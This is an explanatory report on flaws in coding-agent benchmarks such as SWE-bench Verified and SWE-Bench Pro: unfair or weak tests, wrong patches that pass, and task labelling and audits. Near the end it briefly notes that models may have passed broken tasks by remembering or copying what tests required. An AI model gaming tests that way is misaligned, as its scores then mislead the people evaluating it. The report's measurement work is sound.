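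The additions did not remove all the unfair tests either. OpenAI's July 2026 audit found that overly strict tests were still one of the main faults in Pro. Aggarwal and Hu report that a revised version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, corrects 75 tasks whose tests were too narrow, enforcing details such as the order of results or the exact text of a string. People who write requirements by hand can easily overlook one value among many, and Pro's larger changes contain more values to check.

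A builder could give away less by supplying fewer names. Pro's interface section covers every public function and class that the gold patch creates or changes. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes a method called DefUse, which selects only the names through which the tests and the new code interact. The description would then omit a helper function that no test calls, and the solver would still have to design it. Supplying the selected names can prevent failures like the one in `pylint-4551`, but a solver can't learn from a list of names that a date field should return `0-0-0`.

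The most thorough way to match a problem statement to its tests is to write the statement from the tests. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three models from different companies compared each of the benchmark's 4,404 specifications with the hidden tests, without seeing the gold patch. A specification was included only if all three models agreed that a competent engineer could learn from it everything the tests required. *BOBA* acknowledges that the specifications and tests are therefore not independent. If a test expects a wrong value, a specification written from it will require that value too, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

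## Tests that accept wrong solutions

A task's tests can also be too easy to pass, so they accept wrong or incomplete solutions (false acceptances). The execution filters give little protection against this because they run the tests only on the unrepaired code and the gold patch. They don't show whether the tests would reject a partial repair.

### How weak tests get past the filters

SWE-bench (Jimenez et al.) requires only one fail-to-pass test per task, and 60% of its tasks have exactly one. A single test can be enough for maintainers because they also read the code before merging it. Nobody reads the code in a benchmark, so a mistake affects the score only if a test triggers it.

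To solve `seaborn-3010`, a task from a plotting library, a patch must make a curve-fitting function handle missing values. The project's test has values missing from both x and y. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the two lists then differed in length. The patch passed the test, but it fails when values are missing only from x.

The tests for the Pro task `NodeBB-a91721` don't check the requested feature. The request was to let users of this forum software register with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The contributor added no new tests and only adapted existing ones to a function's new inputs. Adapted tests can fail on the old code just because the old function doesn't take those inputs, and they then count as fail-to-pass without checking the feature.

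The NodeBB case comes from an independent audit of 100 random Pro tasks, published the day after OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026. The auditor relied on Claude to analyse the tasks and reported two faults as the joint most common, lenient tests and requirements that go far beyond what the tests check. In `tutanota-09c277`, for example, the tests cover the main function but not the extra implementation details in the requirements, so a model that ignores those details scores the same as one that follows them.

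In its July audit of Pro, OpenAI also checked whether patches that passed the tests were complete solutions. Having a language model read a task can identify requirements that the tests may not cover, but finding out how often agents get those requirements wrong means examining their patches.

### Reading the patches

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4, one of the leading systems of the time. All the patches had passed their tests. Three researchers independently compared each one by hand with the gold patch. They judged 91 correct and attributed 78 (31%) to weak tests: 32 were wrong, 37 were incomplete, and nine changed different files or functions from the gold patch. For the other 82, the solution was already in the issue or its comments.

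The paper gives SWE-agent's corrected resolve rate as 3.97% in one place and 5.49% in another, down from 12.47%. The 3.97% rate counts only the 91 correct patches out of 2,294 tasks. The 5.49% rate comes from subtracting the 160 suspicious patches from SWE-agent's 286 resolved tasks on the leaderboard, which leaves 126. Those 126 include 35 patches that the three authors never judged because the logs didn't confirm that every test had passed, so 3.97% is the safer figure for confirmed solutions. Most of the fall from 12.47% to 3.97% comes from the leaked solutions and those 35 patches, while weak tests account for only 3.4 points.

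Some of the 78 verdicts are debatable, because a developer can often fix a bug in more than one place. The manual reading also has to be repeated for each new agent's patches.

On SWE-bench Verified, 25 of SWE-agent's 112 passing patches (22%) were wrong or incomplete. Developers had reviewed every task, but they were not looking for tests that were too lenient.

### Writing more tests

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose where in a project to add tests and then write them. They ran the new tests on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two authors read the test and both patches and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

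UTBoost reports 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that had been counted as passing across SWE-bench Lite and Verified. New tests exposed some of these patches, and repairing the parser, the program that extracts test results from the log, exposed the rest. When Django printed a test's name on one line and its description on the next, the old parser could record the description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the name. Parser errors affected the recorded tests of 54% of the tasks in Verified. Of the 169 wrong patches there, the new tests caught 92 and the parser repair exposed the other 77.

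These corrections had little effect on scores. The leading agent's score on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. But UTBoost can expose a gap in a task's tests only if an agent has already submitted an incorrect patch that passes because of it. About 18% of the tasks in Verified had no passing patch at the time, so UTBoost could not check their tests.

### Running two patches side by side

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined 877 passing patches from three agents. The study first ran every test file in each repository, not only those that the test patch touches. Of the patches, 68 (7.8%) failed, not counting failures in unstable tests or coding-style checks. One of them, for `django-13279`, encoded session data in a form that an existing function could not decode. The extra tests alone lowered the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 points on average.

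The researchers then built PatchDiff, which prompts a language model with the gold patch and the agent's patch to write a test that only one of them passes. They kept a test if one patch passed it 20 times in a row and the other failed at least once. PatchDiff found that 260 patches, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the gold patch.

A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch isn't necessarily wrong. One author studied 77 of the 260 patches, consulting a second on doubtful cases, to check whether each met the issue's requirements without breaking anything else. The author judged 22 wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify which behaviour the project wanted. In `matplotlib-25311`, for example, saving a figure to a file caused a crash. The agent's patch stopped the crash but left the reloaded figure without its canvas, the object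 it is drawn on, whereas the gold patch kept the canvas available. The issue doesn't specify whether a reloaded figure needs one.

From this sample, the paper estimates that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates resolve rates by 6.4 points on average (6.2 in the abstract). The estimate counts none of the undecidable patches as wrong. Counting all of them as wrong would raise the figures to about 31% and 18 points. More testing can't narrow this range much, because someone would first have to decide what the software should do.

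PatchDiff can also miss errors. It tests only functions that the project's own tests call directly, and it compares patches that agents have written, so it can't find mistakes that no agent has made yet.

### Breaking the gold patch on purpose

Two methods from 2026 find gaps in a task's tests without waiting for an agent to make a mistake. They make the gold patch slightly wrong, then run the existing tests on it. In `astropy-14365`, a file reader should accept the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. An altered patch that accepts only "NO" and "no" still passes because the tests don't include "No", so the builder knows to add that case.

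Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, altered gold patches both with fixed rules, such as replacing > with >=, and with a language model. In 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%), at least one altered patch passed all the tests. This figure measures how common gaps in the tests are, not how often agents' wrong solutions pass because of them. The researchers added 1,014 tests to 211 tasks, keeping a test only if the gold patch passed it and at least one altered patch failed it. The scores of ten leading agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points.

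In one rejected patch, for `django-11276`, the coding agent Trae changed how Django's `escape` function writes special characters but did not update `urlize`, which has to reverse that step when it turns web addresses into links. The original tests checked only `escape`. Li and colleagues read 66 of the 329 rejected patches and judged them invalid, though they mention one ambiguous case.

Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost on the same patches. It rejected 129, the other method rejected 329, and only 14 patches failed under both. The ten agents had about 3,850 passing patches between them, so two unrelated selections of those sizes would share about 11 by chance. Li and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the methods find different errors. If so, many more wrong patches probably remain undiscovered. But the overlap would also be small if many of the rejections came from quirks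 of the added tests.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to UTBoost with the same lead author. It first generated tests to run the lines of code that each gold patch affects, then used altered patches to find what those tests still missed. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents. In a sample of 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, it strengthened the tests for 97, and scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. Pro's tasks are harder than Verified's, but its tests seem no better at catching wrong patches.

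Seven agents appear in both studies with the same original score on Verified:

| Agent | Original score | With Li and colleagues' tests | With SWE-ABS tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
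| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| Trae, June 2025 version | 75.2% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 67.8% | 60.4% |

The SWE-ABS tests lower these agents' scores by about twice as many points as Li and colleagues' tests do. They also change the ranking. Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code leads live-SWE-agent by one point under Li and colleagues' tests but trails it by 3.2 points under SWE-ABS. The SWE-ABS tests may be more thorough, or they may reject more correct patches.

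### When the gold patch is wrong

Both of these methods discard any new test that the gold patch fails, so they can't correct a gold patch that is wrong. The independent audit of Pro found such a case in `flipt-cd2f3b0`, from a program that switches software features on and off. The contributor had made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The test checks the number 3 against the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and expects false, but the operator should return true because 3 is not in the list. The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old test.

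This test rejects a correct implementation of the operator and accepts one that copies the bug. UTBoost and PatchDiff would probably miss the fault, because they examine only patches that pass the original tests. They would never examine the correct implementation, and the one that copies the bug behaves just like the gold patch. Finding the mistake requires comparing the test with what the requirement means.

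### What added tests can demand

Adding a test to a task can only shrink the set of patches that pass. The new test may reject wrong patches, but it may also reject correct ones, turning a false acceptance problem into a false rejection problem.

SWE-ABS did this in `pytest-7205`, where the testing tool pytest crashed while displaying a certain kind of data. The gold patch fixes the crash and also shortens the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test then required the text to be no longer than 42 characters, although the issue sets no limit and the display function's default is 240. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found generated tests tied to details of the gold patch in 53 of them, and rewrote those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks instead would reduce the rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 and the average fall in score from 14.6 to 11.2 points. The 11.2-point figure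 is more cautious because it excludes tasks whose generated tests had already needed correction, which make up about a tenth of the tasks but account for nearly a quarter of the rejections.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by rewriting each gold patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables. They discarded any test that a rewritten patch failed, and had a language model screen the rest. This removed 23% of the candidate tests. But every such rewrite of the pytest patch would still shorten the text to 42 characters, so the rewrites could not have revealed that the test unfairly rejects correct solutions with a different limit.

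Builders could judge a new test by checking whether the old code already handled the case correctly. If it did, a patch that breaks the case is wrong whatever the issue says. Half of the 22 wrong patches in the PatchDiff sample were regressions of this kind. If the behaviour is new, the issue or the project's documentation has to specify it. In `scikit-learn-14496`, one of Li and colleagues' tests distinguishes rounding a number from cutting off its decimals. That test is fair only if a solver could have known which was required.

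`django-10973` is harder to judge. The task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The gold patch converts the password to text, but 25 agents' patches don't, so they fail a SWE-ABS test that supplies a number as the password. Whether they are wrong depends on whether Django accepted numeric passwords before the change.

Running the project's full test suite is the safest first step, because most of those tests check behaviour that the project already relies on. This takes more computing time, and builders have to exclude unstable tests and style checks. For generated tests, builders could use Aggarwal and Hu's four-point scale and keep only tests whose requirements a careful reader could infer from the problem statement.

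Loosening strict tests raises scores, while adding missing tests lowers them. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise the scores of leading submissions on Verified by at most 7 to 12 points, and the tests added in 2026 lower the scores of leading agents by 4 to 18 points. The two corrections apply to different patches, but for some agents their effects on the score could nearly cancel out, so a builder who makes only one correction may make the score less accurate.

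## Classifying tasks by type and difficulty

Benchmark builders label tasks by difficulty and by the kind of work involved, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The labels help them control the mix of tasks and let readers see which kinds of work a model's score comes from. *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,110 tasks that cover bug fixes, new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). VentureBeat reported that coding agents performed fairly consistently on the bug fixes but differed more from one another on new features and refactoring, a pattern that a single resolve rate would hide.

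Rashid and colleagues also published a sample of 500 tasks stratified by type and repository, meaning they drew tasks from each group separately. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) limits bug fixing to 10 of its 80 code tasks, and the rest include work such as testing and data analysis.

Type labels can come from tags in a project's issue tracker, from human annotators or from language models. SWE-Bench++ instead separates features from fixes by running the tests.

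### How far to trust a project's own tags

Maintainers tag issues with words such as "bug" or "enhancement". Jimenez and colleagues counted the tags on the issues behind SWE-bench:

| Category | Tags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | 442 | 19.3% |
| Feature | 167 | 7.3% |
| Regression (something that used to work) | 39 | 1.7% |
| Other | 1,641 | 71.7% |

The SWE-bench paper states that the "absolute majority" of issues are associated with bug fixes, but the issues' tags don't show this. Even if every bug and regression tag belonged to a different task, those tags would cover only 481 of the 2,294 tasks, or 21%. Most of the other tags, such as "help wanted" or the name of a part of the program, don't indicate a type, though 23 "Wrong Result" tags surely describe bugs. The statement may still be true, since bug and regression tags outnumber feature tags by almost three to one.

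Tags that do give a type are often wrong. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2013) examined 7,401 fixed issues from five Java projects. The first author classified all of them by a fixed set of rules, reading the discussion and, where necessary, the code change. The second author then classified the 3,093 issues whose tags the first considered wrong, without seeing the first's choices. They disagreed on 340 and settled those together.

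Of the issues filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else. Improvements to working code made up 9.0%, documentation 5.1%, new features 3.9%, refactoring 2.8% and miscellaneous tasks 13.0%. The true figure could be higher, because nobody rechecked the tags that the first author had accepted. But whether some of these issues were mislabelled depends on what counts as a bug. One report was about a database program that could use too much memory when fetching large amounts of data. Herzig and colleagues class it as an improvement because the program contained no defect, but a user whose server ran out of memory might call it a bug.

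*Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) repeated the check on 11,295 bug reports from 38 Apache projects and found that, in the median project, 42.3% were mislabelled as bugs. Only 1.3% of a sample of issues with other tags were really bugs. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) puts the share of mislabelled bug reports much lower, at roughly 10% to 15%, for 23 GitHub projects.

Probably fewer than a third of benchmark tasks have the wrong label, because requests for documentation or refactoring rarely produce a fail-to-pass test. If the only bug reports in Herzig and colleagues' data that became tasks were those actually describing bugs, improvements or features, about 16% of the tasks would be mislabelled.

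### What selecting by tag leaves out

If builders use tags to choose issues, the tagging habits of each project also determine what enters the dataset. Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRE-Bench*, wanted feature requests for testing AI agents that write software requirements. They downloaded the 600 most recent issues with suitable tags from each of five projects and filtered them in stages:

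| Stage | Issues left |
|---|---|
| Download by tag | 3,000 |
| Check status and user reactions | 1,896 |
| Remove short descriptions | 1,634 |
| Remove bug reports | 1,412 |
| Remove very long discussions | 1,402 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 1,396 |

The benchmark uses only 18 of these, mostly chosen for the number of reactions they received. Feature requests that nobody tagged could not be selected.

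Cheng and colleagues also warn that a GitHub query for several tags returns only the issues that have all of them. A builder who wants issues tagged either "enhancement" or "feature request" must search for each tag separately and merge the results by issue number.

An earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' filter also required words typical of a requirement. Two people checked 30 of the issues this rule had dropped and found that 27 were genuine requirements. In a sample of 50 it had kept, 42 were genuine. The rule was therefore no better than chance at telling requirements from other issues, and they turned it off.

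Developers use some tags too rarely for searches to rely on them. Kamal, Kabir and Islam (2026), in *GitReq*, collected 6,302 requirements in eight categories, such as security and availability (whether a service stays up). Their standard search, which combined tags and keywords, found 8,352 candidates for security but only seven for availability. When they also searched by related tags and by keywords alone, they found 12,281 candidates for availability and kept 738. Kamal and colleagues take the large share of security and performance issues in their dataset as a sign of what developers care about. The availability searches suggest that this share also reflects which concerns developers tag.

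### Labels from people and language models

Human coders and language models can label issues that have no tags, but they first need to know whether to classify the issue's text or the developer's work, since the two can differ. In `scikit-learn-14520`, the issue reads like a bug report about an ignored parameter, while the pull request starts to phase the parameter out. Herzig and colleagues classified issues by the work the developer did. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) instead used a language model to classify the problem statements. It found that most tasks in SWE-bench Verified were fixes, but cautions that some labels may be wrong.

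Published labels for the same benchmarks can conflict. *SWE-Compass* (2025) classified all 2,480 tasks in five benchmarks, including Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, as bug fixes. This can't be right for Pro, whose tasks include new features, such as adding Google Books as a source for Open Library. *RealSWE* (2026) sorted tasks from Verified and Pro into bug fixes and feature requests.

Language models can also struggle with finer categories. Kamal and colleagues gave four models definitions of their eight categories but no examples. The best, GPT-5.2, had an average F1 score of 0.641 out of 1, where F1 combines precision and recall. Newer models may do better.

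Researchers often measure how well two coders agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree. The chance term, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, but in the same proportions as before. Suppose two people label 100 issues:

| | Second coder: bug | Second coder: feature |
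|---|---|---|
| First coder: bug | 85 | 5 |
| First coder: feature | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 issues, so p_o is 0.90. Each calls 90% of the issues bugs, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. If each had instead called half the issues bugs, the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80.

The lower value is a warning for a benchmark that consists mostly of bug fixes. At least one coder called 15 of these issues features, but the coders agreed on only five, so results reported for "features" would depend heavily on who labelled them. The check of OpenRE-Bench's keyword rule had a similar imbalance, and κ was 0.65 even though the two raters disagreed on only eight of 80 issues.

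Coders can reach higher agreement on issue types. For *ISSUELIGHTER*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people sort 520 issues from three Python projects into six types, because tagging varied between the projects and some issues had no tags. Their kappa was 0.88. Kamal and colleagues report 0.72, using Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders. They then discarded 2,152 texts, including 706 that raised several concerns, so the remaining texts are easier to classify than ordinary issues. Kappa measures only consistency, so two coders who apply the same bad rule can still agree perfectly.

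### Bug fixes that contain other changes

A correctly labelled task can still include other kinds of work. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020), four people labelled every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. A label counted if at least three of them agreed on it.

Of the changed lines, 25.1% fixed the bug, and most of the rest were tests or documentation. In production code, which excludes tests and examples, 49.2% of the lines fixed the bug and 21.7% were documentation. The coders reached no consensus on another 14.3%, mostly because they disagreed about whether a line belonged to the fix. The median commit was less mixed, with 75% of its production lines fixing the bug. Refactoring appeared in 7.8% of commits and unrelated improvements in 2.9%.

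Herbold and colleagues estimate that between 12% and 35% of bugs, depending on how one counts the disputed lines, had fixes mixed with changes that could distort research on automatic repair. Documentation and refactoring usually stay in the gold patch, so its line count can greatly overstate the size of the fix.

### Difficulty by size and by estimated time

Many benchmark builders still estimate difficulty from the number of changed lines, which is easy to compute. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a ByteDance benchmark of 1,632 tasks in seven languages, instead uses annotators' estimates of how long each task would take. Tasks of up to 15 minutes count as easy, those of up to an hour as medium, and longer ones as hard. Two people labelled each task and then agreed on a final answer. A team of 14 engineers checked that the labels for each language were at least 80% accurate, so up to 20% could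 still be wrong.

Tasks estimated to take longer usually have larger patches. In Python, the average gold patch has 5 changed lines for easy tasks, 14 for medium and 56 for hard. But in Rust, the average is 319 lines for easy tasks and 114 for medium ones, because some easy tasks repeat the same simple edit many times.

For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's annotators estimated how long an experienced developer would need to decide on a solution and write it, assuming that the task had no flaws. They expected 196 of the 500 tasks to take under 15 minutes and 45 to take over an hour, but nobody timed developers doing the work.

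Verified has few long tasks even though OpenAI kept as many as it could. Its annotators expected 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks they reviewed, or about 377, to take over an hour. If the 45 in Verified are the only long tasks that passed the review, the pass rate was 12% for long tasks and about 37% for shorter ones. Longer changes involve more details that an issue can omit and more arbitrary choices that tests can require. Some annotators may also have given confusing tasks longer estimates, despite being told to assume the tasks had no flaws.

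Difficulty labels can help separate flawed tasks from hard ones. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified. Verified's larger share of easy tasks does not fully explain the rise, because OpenAI found that average scores also rose within each difficulty band, most clearly in the two easiest. Some of the original tasks had therefore seemed hard because they were flawed.

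The labels also make comparisons between languages fairer. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a version of the Agentless system, resolved 44.6% of Python tasks and 2.0% of JavaScript tasks. The Python tasks came from Verified, where only 9% are hard, while 68% of the JavaScript tasks are. To adjust for this, one can multiply the model's Python score in each band by that band's share of the JavaScript tasks:

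0.028 × 64.4% + 0.295 × 35.6% + 0.677 × 11.1% = 19.8%

Adjusting the Python score to match the JavaScript mix of difficulty lowers it to 19.8%, which shrinks the gap from 43 points to 18. The adjustment is only as reliable as the time estimates, which different groups of annotators made for the two languages. One group might have estimated 50 minutes for a task that the other would have estimated at 70.

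### Difficulty by model failure

Some benchmark builders label a task hard if strong models fail it. This method needs no annotators, but the labels depend on which models are tested, and a task whose tests reject every correct solution gets the highest difficulty rating.

Builders can compare model failures with developers' time estimates. If developers expect a task to take under 15 minutes but every strong model fails it, the builder should check the problem statement and tests before labelling the task hard.

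## Judging task quality by people and by models

Someone has to read each task to decide whether the problem statement is clear and the tests are fair, because running the tests can't show either. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers do this for SWE-bench, and the tasks they approved became SWE-bench Verified.

### The 2024 review

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test developers. Those who passed reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench, with three developers reviewing each task independently. They did not have to know a project beforehand, but they had time to get to know its code.

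OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked each reviewer to open the original pull request and look through it before anything else. The reviewer then read the issue text, ignoring the discussion and any linked pages, and rated its clarity. Next came the gold patch, the test patch and a rating of whether the tests would accept other good solutions. Both ratings ran from 0 to 3:

| Rating | Problem statement | Tests |
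|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear about what a solution must do | Accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Leaves gaps, but has a sensible interpretation | Accept most correct solutions, but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague about what would count as success | May reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad, or about something else |

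Reviewers had to justify each rating in at least 100 characters. They also estimated the task's difficulty, reported any other major problem and stated how confident they were.

OpenAI treated a 2 or a 3 as severe and used the worst of the three ratings, so a single reviewer could remove a task. The shares of flagged tasks given earlier, 38.3% for statements and 61.1% for tests, therefore include every task that at least one reviewer flagged. With other major problems included, the review removed 68.3% of tasks and left about 539. OpenAI needed 500, so it left out only about 39 approved tasks. It kept as many of the long tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random.

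### What the worst-rating rule costs

Using the worst rating sacrifices sound tasks in order to catch more flawed ones. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags a sound task with probability 0.15 and spots a real flaw with probability 0.6, independently of the other two. A sound task then survives with probability 0.85³, or 61%, so the rule loses 39% of sound tasks. A flawed task survives only if all three reviewers miss the flaw, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 6%. Stricter conditions for removing a task reverse the balance:

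| A task goes if | Sound tasks lost | Flawed tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer flags it | 39% | 6% |
| At least two flag it | 6% | 35% |
| All three flag it | 0.3% | 78% |

OpenAI had far more candidates than it needed, so the top row was a reasonable choice. It keeps only 6% of flawed tasks, but the flawed share of the finished benchmark would be higher. If reviewers with these error rates removed 68.3% of the tasks, 54% of the original tasks would have to be flawed. The flawed tasks they approved would then make up 11% of all approved tasks, or about 55 in 500.

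OpenAI's reviewers often disagreed. OpenAI published every rating, and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) used the ratings to collect the tasks on which all three reviewers agreed. Its counts imply that all three flagged the statement in only about 61 of the 651 tasks where at least one did, and the tests in about 321 of 1,038.

Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters:

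α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The paper reports an alpha of 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the statements (0.21 elsewhere in the paper). Both are below its minimum for trustworthy labels, which is about 0.67.

Such low agreement could mean that individual reviewers raised many false alarms, so the rule discarded many good tasks. It could also mean that each reviewer missed many real flaws, and then more flaws than expected got past all three. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

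### Why flawed tasks got through

The calculation above assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, but people who read the same material in the same order tend to overlook the same things. Suppose a fifth of all flaws cannot be found by reading the task alone, and each reviewer spots each of the other flaws with probability 0.75. Each reviewer still detects a flaw with probability 0.6 on average, but the share of flaws that all three miss rises from 6% to 21%.

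*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* provides direct evidence of such shared blind spots. Two researchers went through the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three reviewers had approved and removed 148 (22%), either because a test required an exact error message that the statement didn't give or because the two could not agree on the task. OpenAI had explicitly told its reviewers to watch for tests that required unstated error messages.

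The same instructions mention tests that depend on a new function name. The tests for `pylint-4551` import `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, yet the task entered Verified, so none of its three reviewers could have rated the tests as severely flawed. The order of work may have contributed, because a reviewer who has already read the pull request knows that `get_annotation` exists and finds it natural to see it in the tests.

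Unfamiliar code makes these details harder to judge. In a study by Oliva and colleagues, seven software engineering researchers, all with at least three years' professional experience, applied OpenAI's scales to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym. Each task took two people 20 to 40 minutes, and switching to a new project could add up to two hours. Over seven weeks and about 882 hours of work, weekly agreement never reached the minimum, ranging from 0.24 to 0.46 for statements and from −0.01 to 0.39 for tests. Agreement on tests was highest in a week dominated by pydantic, a library the team had already discussed at length, and lowest in the week they reached SQLGlot, which they did not know well.

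The 2024 reviewers also lacked evidence from model attempts. In August 2024 the best agents resolved 20% of SWE-bench, so a failed attempt was very weak evidence about a task's quality. By the February 2026 audit, OpenAI could select tasks based on o3's failures over 64 runs and investigate why solutions that looked correct had not passed.

Part of the apparent failure is due to a change of standard. Verified accepts tests rated 1, which may reject unusual correct solutions. Aggarwal and Hu told their model judges to flag a task if they could describe any reasonable fix that would fail, even if most developers would have made the choice the tests require. The 2024 reviewers may therefore have understood some of the 117 flagged Verified tasks correctly and approved them under a more lenient rule.

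### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues had a professional engineer review every problem to clarify the description, remove ambiguous tests and confirm that it could be solved. OpenAI checked the 731 public tasks in its July 2026 audit.

An automated filter first read each task's instructions and tests together with recorded attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

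- Investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each flagged task with access to its repository. They could run the tests and look for conventions in nearby code that would settle an apparent ambiguity. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task after training on the categories and borderline cases. They assigned a label and a severity rating, and passed disagreements on for further review. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

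OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30% of the benchmark being broken. The faults were overly strict tests, underspecified task statements, tests that check too little, and misleading task statements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading statement in an Open Library task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

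The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement on the kind of fault, not on whether a task was broken, although The Decoder presents it as the two sides agreeing on 74% of cases. The largest difference was over tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (30 tasks) in the agents' review. The engineers also gave several labels to more tasks than the agents did.

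OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, yet the engineers identified only 249 of the 286 flagged tasks as broken. The severity ratings may account for the other 37, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

### How much the audit can establish

The 445 tasks that the filter passed received no deeper review. If 5% of them were broken, the number of broken tasks would rise by 22 and their share by three percentage points. Tasks whose tests check too little are the most likely to be missing from the count, because the filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts. If every model passes such a task with an incomplete solution, there are no failed attempts to investigate.

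The two reviews were also less independent than they look. Both started from the same 286 tasks, and the engineers could consult the pipeline's analysis after forming a first opinion. OpenAI also did not report mixing in tasks believed to be sound, so we don't know how often either group would call a good task broken. Mixing in a hundred unflagged tasks without telling the reviewers would have helped estimate how many flawed tasks the filter missed and how often the reviewers flagged sound ones.

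As with Verified, the broken tasks don't set a firm upper limit on scores. The best score in OpenAI's account is 80.3%, or 587 tasks passed. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that check too little were the main fault in only 30 of the 200, so they can't explain all of these passes. A page on SWE-Bench Pro by the software vendor Morph lists a later vendor-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If that score covers the same 731 tasks, the model passed at least 126 of the 200 broken ones.

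Models may have passed by guessing, remembering or copying what the tests required, but the reviewers may also have judged some workable tasks too harshly.

### Corrections to Pro

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, it named no replacement and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. In October 2026, Scale AI's page for the benchmark still listed 731 public tasks and did not mention the audit. However, Morph reports that Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a validated public set of 642 tasks, on 22 September. The scores on Scale's public leaderboard had not changed by 24 October.

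The new set is 89 tasks smaller than the old one. If Scale only deleted tasks, at least 111 of the 200 that OpenAI's agents and researcher judged broken remain in it. Scale could have repaired those instead, which would preserve more of the benchmark.

Outside researchers chose to repair faulty tasks when they built SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the builders gathered 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them. Public reports had therefore identified about half as many tasks as OpenAI's two reviews did.

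### Labels from language models

After trying to repeat the Verified review by hand, Oliva and colleagues built SPICE, a program that labels tasks on OpenAI's two scales. To judge a statement, a language model reads the issue with a checklist drawn from reasons that OpenAI's reviewers wrote. To judge the tests, the model also gets the gold patch, the test patch and a condensed map of the repository. SPICE does this three times and takes the majority label.

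Labelling 1,000 tasks with a model cost $5.10. Oliva and colleagues estimate that human labels would cost about $100,000, assuming four people each spend 20 minutes per task at $75 an hour. One of the four is a moderator, whom OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention. Without the moderator, the estimate would be $75,000.

On 110 tasks, SPICE agreed with the majority of OpenAI's reviewers on 87.3% of statements and 68.5% of tests. Most statements are clear, so a program that approved all of them would also score well on statements. In a separate check, people who read SPICE's explanations agreed with 93.5% of its labels for statements and 60% of its labels for tests. SPICE tended to be too strict about simple but valid tests. When the readers rejected its label for the tests, its three runs had usually disagreed, so a benchmark builder could have a person review the tasks where the runs disagree.

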